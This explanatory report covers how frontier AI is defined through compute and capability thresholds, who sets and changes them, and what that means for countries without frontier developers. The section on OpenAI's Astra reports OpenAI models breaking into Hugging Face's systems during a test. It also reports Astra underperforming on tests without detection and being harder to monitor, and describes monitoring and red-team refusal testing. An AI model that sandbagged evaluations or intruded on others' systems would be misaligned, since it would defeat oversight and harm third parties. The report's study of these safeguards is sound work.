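# Who Sets the Thresholds, Risk Categories and Priorities for Frontier AI, and What That Means for Countries Without Frontier Developers

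## Frontier models, frontier developers and non-frontier countries

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many tasks, such as writing text, producing software and answering chemistry questions, whereas older AI systems did one job, such as playing chess. A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train frontier models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, governments and the companies themselves have written rules specifically for these models because they expect the worst new dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, to appear there first. Anyone who writes such a rule has to decide which models it covers, which harms matter and how much ability is too much. Most countries have no company that trains frontier models,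 but their citizens use the models and are affected by them. People therefore dispute how much say these countries have in those decisions and how much they should have.

### Training compute

Lawmakers most often identify frontier models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it to improve its output, and every adjustment takes additions and multiplications. Engineers count these in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, compares the process to using an abacus, with compute corresponding roughly to the number of times the beads move.

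Compute thresholds count the total number of operations used to train a model, however fast the computer performs them. A slow computer that runs for a year can perform more operations than a fast one that runs for a day. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act accordingly refers to "the cumulative amount of computation". Under Recital 111, that total includes pre-training (the long initial stage, usually on huge quantities of text), the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning. Some journalists have made the common mistake of writing "operations per second" instead. A 2024 Associated Press story, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, gave the American threshold as 10^26 operations per second.

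The slip turns a workable rule into an impossible one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million times that of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 performs something like 10^15 operations a second, so all that capacity working together would manage roughly 2 × 10^22. A threshold of 10^26 per second would lie thousands of times beyond that, and no model could ever meet it. A total of 10^26, on the other hand, is about a month's work for 100,000 such chips at realistic efficiency. (The main legal thresholds are totals of 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York.)

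### A frontier that moves

For the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments first met to discuss these risks, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of that summit, uses similar wording. Other bodies use different criteria. The research group Epoch AI, in its *Large-scale AI models* database, counts a model as frontier if its training compute was among the five highest at the time of its release. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, uses a looser test for membership. According to its *Our mission*, a model qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve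 months. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that two legal terms, "dual-use foundation model" in a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) and "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the EU AI Act, are not synonyms for "frontier model", though all three are aimed at roughly the same systems.

The choice of definition determines whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, counts as a frontier model. It is the strongest open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives it 337 points on a capability index, compared with 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi falls short of the frontier under the Bletchley wording but comfortably passes the Forum's test, since no publicly available closed model had reached its score before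 September 2026.

Under any of these definitions, the set of frontier models keeps changing. In 2020 only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*; in 2023 developers released over 40 at that scale. Sexton's memo of May 2026 listed seven frontier models, including ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and by December newer models had overtaken both. A compute threshold fixed in law does not adjust to these changes. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030, most of which will be far behind the frontier.

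### What gets defined, and who acts on it

Rule-writers define risk categories and capability thresholds as well as compute thresholds. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law or policy applies to a model. A risk category is a class of harm that developers have to assess, such as cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards.

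Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. Because that exceeds the EU's compute threshold, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on the company, even if nobody has shown that the model can do anything dangerous. Biological weapons are a risk category, so the company also tests for that risk. If the tests show that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it may have crossed a capability threshold, in which case the company must provide the protections it promised. A small model that specialists have tuned well might cross only the capability threshold, and a very large one might cross only the compute threshold.

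The term "systemic risk" causes particular confusion, because two officials can agree that it deserves priority and have entirely different harms in mind. In the EU Act, it means risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use it for harms that come from changes in society, such as labour-market disruption and the loss of human autonomy.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states its capability thresholds, its tests and the safeguards each threshold triggers. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. An AI safety institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a government-backed body that tests advanced models.

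Different bodies often hold the powers to write a definition, to test whether a model meets it and to enforce what follows. CAISI tests models, and its closer checks depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, as Sexton notes. The European Commission defines and enforces. It can amend the thresholds in Article 51 and designate an individual model as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A developer holds all three powers over its own safety framework, except where a law has begun to constrain it. It writes the threshold, runs the test and decides whether to hold the model back.

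A country without a frontier developer can easily copy a definition. Testing is harder because, although its researchers can examine an open-weight model as closely as they like, with a closed model they need the developer's cooperation for anything beyond ordinary use. Enforcement requires leverage over the company, and the company's home government has an advantage here that other countries can't gain by copying a definition. In June 2026, the United States used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

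### How concentrated frontier development is

The widest gap is in investment and spending. Private AI investment in 2025 totaled $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford HAI, and The Next Web (2026) reported that California alone accounted for $218 billion. The Chinese figure understates the country's effort because, as Brookings cautions, it excludes much state-directed funding. Brookings expects five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI. The British government, the largest public spender on AI contracts in Europe, committed a total of $1.6 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

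AI chips have mostly gone where the investment has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined. The same five American companies owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Training may be even more concentrated. Poleg, a commentator who charted Epoch AI's database in August 2026, found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of the models in it.

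AI development looks less concentrated when measured by the number of models. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 50 "notable" models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Hong Kong. But "notable" is a broader category than "frontier", because Epoch AI, which maintains the list, also includes models for historical significance or frequent citation. LG AI Research in South Korea had four entries, as many as China's DeepSeek, though few people would consider the two equally close to the frontier.

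The best evidence of distance from the frontier is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These figures probably understate the distance to the best models because, as Raschka acknowledges, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

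The United States leads, but by these figures China is also a frontier country under all but the strictest definition. It has about a seventh of the American compute, and one of its companies gives away a model roughly three months behind the best on sale. The large gap is between China and the countries below it. Governments elsewhere can download a model close to the frontier, but they have no authority over the company that made it.

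### Which countries are non-frontier

A non-frontier country has no developer under its jurisdiction that trains frontier models. The term describes what a country's companies build, not its wealth or influence. "Global South" refers to the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. A "middle power" is a state other than the United States or China with significant economic or diplomatic influence. These categories only partly overlap. Japan is a non-frontier middle power outside the Global South, and many people count China in the Global South although its developers are second only to America's.

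| Country | Developer at the frontier? | Middle power? | Global South? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Hosts one; the parent company is American | Yes | No |
| France | Borderline, probably no | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No, but a close follower | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes, through capital and energy | No, by income |
| Singapore | No | Arguable | No, by income |
| India | No | Yes | Yes |
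| Kenya | No | Mainly within its region | Yes |

The United Kingdom is the hardest country to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so frontier research takes place in Britain and the people who do it are subject to British law. But Alphabet owns the company, Stanford HAI lists DeepMind's models under Google, and the US government has more power than the British government over Alphabet and most of its computing. For questions of control, the UK fits better among the non-frontier countries, although its AI Security Institute gives it more testing capacity than almost any of them.

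France has an independent developer, Mistral, but whether it is a frontier developer is unsettled. Sexton put Mistral Large 3 on his list of seven, but it is an open-weight model, and Kimi now leads that field. Lexis+ reported that Epoch AI placed an earlier model, Mistral Large 2, above the EU's compute threshold, but more than 30 models had crossed that threshold by mid-2025. Brookings adds that Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as a funder and customer. If Mistral did reach the frontier, France would immediately change category, and the definition should allow for that.

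South Korea's position depends less on which count is used. The country's science ministry counts eight notable South Korean models in 2025, while Stanford HAI counts five. Part of the difference may be timing, since Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list and Stanford HAI used a snapshot from February 2026. Brookings judges Korean models "not on par" with the best American and Chinese systems. But South Korea produces much of the memory that AI chips need, which gives it leverage that the label "non-frontier" doesn't reflect.

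The United Arab Emirates once looked closer to the frontier than it does now. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* named Meta and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute as developers of the largest downloadable models. More recently, the country has drawn attention as a site for computing. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) opens with a picture of a model of the Stargate data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. Hosting a data centre puts chips within the country's borders but does not make any Emirati company a frontier developer.

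Singapore's strength in AI is its skilled workforce, while the Emirates' is infrastructure. According to Stanford HAI's data, Singapore and Switzerland have the most AI researchers and developers per head in the world. No Singaporean model appears in the 2025 chart of notable models, but the chart covers only selected places, so Singapore may have produced some that it omits.

India and Kenya are the only two of the seven in the Global South. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report in which he spoke for "India and the Global South" and asked for fair access to compute and data. Kenya, like the other six, nominated an expert to the panel that advised on the report, but it has far less market and diplomatic power than India to press a developer. In many countries in Kenya's region, probably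 fewer than one person in ten uses AI.

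## How the training-compute thresholds were chosen

The figure of 10^26 FLOP entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", which, as LawAI describes, it defined in two ways. The main definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make CBRN weapons. Because a company could hardly tell in advance whether its next model would meet this definition, the order added a numerical test, to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote a better one. The test covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

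The Commerce Department had not finished its replacement for the placeholder threshold when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The placeholder outlasted the order because state legislators had already begun copying it.

The European Union chose a threshold ten times lower, 10^25. Among general-purpose models, the executive order covered all those above 10^26 and none below it, but in the EU, passing 10^25 only creates a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. To decide whether to designate a model below the threshold, the European Commission applies the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users.

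### What technical basis the numbers have

Neither figure came with a published derivation. Recital 111 of the EU Act describes total computation as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities, which supports measuring compute but doesn't explain why the threshold is 10^25. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado concludes that there is "no strong technical basis" for any of the current definitions.

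There is good evidence for the weaker claim that compute tracks capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, summarises research on "scaling laws", which found that a model's error in predicting text falls at a predictable rate as developers add compute and data. Lower error goes with better performance on many useful tasks, though the match isn't exact. But the curve is smooth and doesn't mark a point at which models become dangerous, so legislators can't use it to decide between 10^25, 10^26 or something in between.

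The most likely explanation for the two figures is how they compared with the models of the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is generally thought to be the first model above 10^25, and Caputo notes that it and similar models already qualified under the EU Act. According to Maldonado, no model on the market had reached 10^26 when Biden signed the order. The EU threshold therefore covered the best existing models, while the American one applied only to the next generation. Choosing between them meant deciding whom to regulate and how soon, and officials could reasonably have decided either way.

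### How 10^26 spread through American law

In 2024, California's legislature used the 10^26 threshold in a bill called SB 1047. LawAI compares two versions of the bill. The one that the state Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The performance test would have kept the law effective if developers learned to get the same ability from less compute. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced this test with a limit on the law's reach, requiring that a model above 10^26 also cost more than $100 million to train. At 2024 prices the cost requirement exempted no models, because any 10^26 model cost more than that, but it would exempt more and more of them as computing gets cheaper.

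Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto statement, he asked for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and a working group of experts then produced a report, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The successor bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, nevertheless has the same 10^26 threshold. None of the statute's sixteen legislative findings, reproduced in AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions computing power. The finding closest to a reason for the threshold is a stated wish to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

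SB 53 also left out the executive order's lower threshold for biological models, which was 10^23 operations. The law applies only to foundation models, which it defines as trained on broad data and designed for general output. It therefore doesn't cover a specialised model trained on genetic sequences, however much compute the developer uses.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original text combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million compute cost. The text also covered distilled models (small models trained to imitate large ones). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the cost criterion and the coverage of distilled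 models, and adopted California's wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws share "the same core regulatory template", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted version has the 10^26 definition. In all three states, the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

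A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same number. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill classifies companies by spending as well as revenue (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending. The spending test covers a company that trains enormous models before it has much revenue, which the state laws would treat as small.

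The bill is not close to passage. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. None of the 11 AI bills that did clear committee over the summer had reached the House floor as of 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

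By 2026, the main argument for the 10^26 threshold was that other legislatures had already adopted it. This argument is reasonable, because a company that has to satisfy several states would much rather count its training compute once, and slightly different thresholds in each state would probably not make anyone safer. South Korea has also adopted 10^26. But the later laws' agreement adds no evidence that the number is right, since they all trace back to one placeholder.

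### Calculating a model's training compute

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

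A model with 70 billion parameters might be trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the amount of text that Caputo reports for leading models in early 2025. Multiplying 6 by 7 × 10^10 parameters and by 1.5 × 10^13 tokens gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would require 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

| Model, trained on 15 trillion tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Above the EU line (10^25)? | Above the US lines (10^26)? |
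|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion parameters | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion active at a time | 2.9 × 10^24 | No | No |

(The US lines are those of California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act bill.)

The model in the last row is a "mixture of experts", a common design in which each token uses only a small share of the model's parameters. Only these active parameters go into the formula. Such a model can be more than twice the size of the 400-billion-parameter one and still need less than a tenth of the training compute.

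The formula covers the main training run, but the legal totals include more. SB 53 adds any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. Recital 111 of the EU Act also counts the generation of synthetic training data, which the American texts don't mention. Counting synthetic data can put a model over a threshold. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model had generated 5 trillion of the tokens used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this would add 4 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to about 1.03 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold.

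Most developers in non-frontier countries adapt somebody else's model instead of training their own. SB 53 probably does not cover them, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A Kenyan company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for Swahili would use a tiny fraction of the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, which was also far beyond what a small company could spend.

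### How many models are above each line

Developers rarely publish the parameter and token counts of their best models, so outsiders have to infer training compute from the chips a company owned, the length of the training run or the model's scores. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, which is enough to put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it. This is the main reason sources disagree about which models qualify.

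Epoch AI's count of more than 30 models above 10^25 dates from mid-2025. The number is certainly higher now, though no later count is as firm. Maldonado identifies Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model to exceed 10^26. She also cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 and 2030 are about ten and over 200. These figures suggest that between ten and thirty models exceed 10^26 at the end of 2026. Any model above 10^26 is also above 10^25, so if the projections hold, the EU's presumption will apply to well over 200 models by 2030.

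These are extrapolations, and they assume that developers keep increasing training compute. They also count models, whereas the laws place duties on companies. A company that releases ten models above the threshold is still one company with one safety framework. The growth from a handful of models to 200 will therefore overstate the growth in the number of regulated companies, perhaps by a lot.

### Objections to compute as a measure

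LawAI describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. It warns that definitions with nested proxies tend to drift from their purpose.

The most widely cited objection is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach the same ability. If researchers halved the compute required every year, a model as capable as today's 10^26-operation models would need only 10^25 operations in a little over three years, and no American law would cover it. A fixed threshold will eventually miss dangerous models even if efficiency improves more slowly.

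Developers can also derive a capable model from an existing one. Maldonado lists several methods, including distillation, pruning (deleting parameters that contribute little) and quantization (storing parameters less precisely). A pruned or quantized copy of a 10^26 model probably remains covered in California, because the statutory total includes the original training run. Distillation creates the most serious gap, because a distilled model has its own training run, which uses much less compute and is counted from zero. New York's legislators wrote a clause to address this problem but then removed it to match California's law.

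A third difficulty is that training totals leave out the compute a model uses after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they do better when they have more computing power for this. Caputo argues that the EU's phrase about cumulative compute used for training would have to be "stretched quite far" to include the real source of such a model's abilities. Huge training runs also need scarce chips and energy, so the companies at the frontier are few and easy to identify. He expected that if abilities came mainly from other techniques, many more companies could reach the frontier and regulators would no longer know whom to watch.

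SB 53, enacted after Caputo wrote in early 2025, weakens part of his objection. The statute expressly counts compute used for reinforcement learning, which is how developers teach models to reason, so the legal total rises as companies use more compute for it. The compute models use to answer customers is still not counted, and it is hard to see how a training threshold could ever include it, because the amount depends on what customers ask.

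The opposite complaint is that compute thresholds cover too much, since most of the models above 10^26 in 2030 will be far behind the frontier. Maldonado calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. In the American states, the requirements are fairly light for smaller companies. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents, but doesn't need a safety framework.

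Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these points but reply that compute is an easy-to-apply first filter. As LawAI notes, it is a single quantity that people can measure and verify, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. Testing for dangerous capabilities can't start until a model exists, and it takes specialists and time. A regulator with a small staff can use compute to decide which twenty models to test and ignore thousands of others.

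The reply works where a second stage follows the filter, as in the EU. The Commission can add a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that its model above the threshold should be exempt. The American laws have no second stage. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside SB 53 even if everyone agrees that it is dangerous. An earlier draft of the bill covered more models, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the amendments. The legislature was aware of the gap, since it found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

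Maldonado would prefer Congress to direct CAISI, the American testing body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with industry, and to update it regularly. That would probably identify risky models more accurately, but it would also give more power to whoever designs and runs the tests. If a developer discloses its figures, the Kenyan or Portuguese government can use the formula above to calculate whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. It could not check a capability finding without access to the model and people able to test it.

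### Who can change the numbers

| Rule | Who can change the number | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block |
| California SB 53 | State legislature | New statute; yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | State legislature | New statute; yearly recommendations from a new state office from 2028 |
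| Illinois SB 315 | State legislature | New statute; yearly recommendations from the emergency management agency from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only; Congress in either direction | Federal regulation, with a review at least every two years; or a new statute |

The European Commission has the most freedom to change its threshold. Article 51 lets it respond to better algorithms or more efficient hardware through delegated acts, which amend details of a law without passing a new one.

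California nearly adopted a similar arrangement. Drafts of SB 53 would have given the state's Attorney General power to adjust the definitions by regulation, but the final version replaced this with advice to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also provide for a yearly report with recommended updates, which legislators are free to ignore.

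The FRONTIER Act would allow the Under Secretary to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, identifies this as a flaw, and the bill's wording supports the criticism. The bill instructs the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it includes the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If they made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the Under Secretary would be required to include it but could not lower the threshold to do so.

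Federal rulemaking is also slow. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports agency estimates of six months to more than four years for a single rule, with an average of three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. Minor changes can be quicker, and Congress can authorise a faster procedure, but the FRONTIER Act instead adds a delay of at least 180 days before a newly published threshold takes effect. By comparison, training compute at the frontier rose from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in under two years, between GPT-4 and Grok 3.

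Foreign governments have almost no formal part in setting these thresholds. EU member states are the exception. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act, and national governments can block the act through the Council if enough of them agree. Portugal and Estonia, which have no frontier developers, therefore have a small say in the 10^25 threshold. The United Kingdom, India and Kenya have no formal say, although their companies must comply if they put a covered model on the European market.

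Any interested party, including a foreign government, can comment on a proposed US federal regulation. California's process was similarly open. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited views on the definitions from academics, industry, the open-source community and "governmental entities", without limiting the last group to American ones, and accepted them until 1 June 2026. The department must consider these comments, along with thresholds in international standards and federal law. Under the statute, it is to align with a federal definition wherever that is consistent with the law's purposes, but it only has to take international standards into account. In August 2026, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* did not yet list the department's first report as filed.

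## How developers define dangerous capabilities

A government can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but not to determine which of them are dangerous. Regulators and the public mostly rely on capability thresholds for that, and developers wrote nearly all of these in their own safety frameworks.

Developers can set thresholds for risks or outcomes instead of capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the options. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given amount of harm. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives an example from the US aviation regulator. A failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators can enforce that limit because they have decades of data on aircraft failures. Nobody has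 comparable data for frontier models, which change every few months and have thousands of uses. Meta chose an outcome threshold in 2025. It listed outcomes that it would not tolerate and tested whether a model could uniquely enable someone to bring one about.

Most developers settled on capability thresholds, which the Forum calls an "effective compromise". A model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen is more closely tied to actual harm than the number of operations used to train it, and is easier to measure than the probability that it will cause mass death. The Forum concedes that a capability threshold can fail to account for how people would use a system once it is on sale.

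### From threat scenario to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one of the clearest versions of the procedure, and biological weapons are the easiest case to follow.

OpenAI begins with a threat scenario, an account of who might do what with a model and how much harm would result. It considers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In one scenario, terrorists without specialist training use a model to make a known pathogen.

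Developers then describe the ability that would make this scenario realistic. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found then does not qualify. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the worst known pathogens, or if it completes the whole engineering process with laboratory equipment and no human help.

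Nobody can test for these abilities directly, since that would mean helping novices to make a pathogen, so OpenAI uses indirect tests. Its testers ask the model for sensitive information about each stage of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. They also check whether the model can order materials over the internet. OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, and it can add slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks on the model by human experts. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals.

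The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results, which are not decisive on their own, and judges whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. For a Critical model, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never intends to sell the model. The Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to go ahead, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

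The weakest part of this procedure is probably how well the tests measure the ability. A model might answer every question about a laboratory technique correctly, but the novice might still fail to carry it out because lab work takes practice. Tests can also understate the danger, because users may later find better prompts or tools than the testers had. OpenAI therefore treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

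### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI put a model at the Critical level for the first time in 2026, because of the danger of cyberattack. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

In OpenAI's scenario, one attacker uses a model to find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software, and so breaks into military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. The ability that would make this possible involves "zero-days", flaws that the makers of the software don't yet know about. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

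- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, starting from only a general goal.

OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to build attacks on known flaws. Astra scored 100%. The company suspected that answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). Human experts then directed it at a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer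 when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability. On 1 September it announced that Astra had met the threshold, and two days later it released the model.

By then OpenAI had added several safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse more reliably, and in tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with a cyberattack, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also had automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looked unauthorised. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that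 the company's internal monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the expert tests in its published evidence involved a browser and an operating system. OpenAI therefore had to judge that a model able to defeat those could defeat many others. That inference is sensible, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in ordinary use. But another company with identical results could have decided that its model fell just short of the threshold.

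The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI already suspected that Astra was Critical but was still rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The company had paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It then continued smaller-scale work and restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

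*Path to Astra* does say in general terms that the safeguards must robustly stop attackers from misusing the model, and rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It is debatable whether such a broad statement specifies a standard, and OpenAI was interpreting its own rule.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra respected security restrictions better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. When researchers pushed the model to underperform on tests, it could do so without being noticed. This matters for every later threshold decision because the procedure depends on tests that show what a model can really do.

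### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic published the first of the three main frameworks in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; the company announced a rewrite in August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
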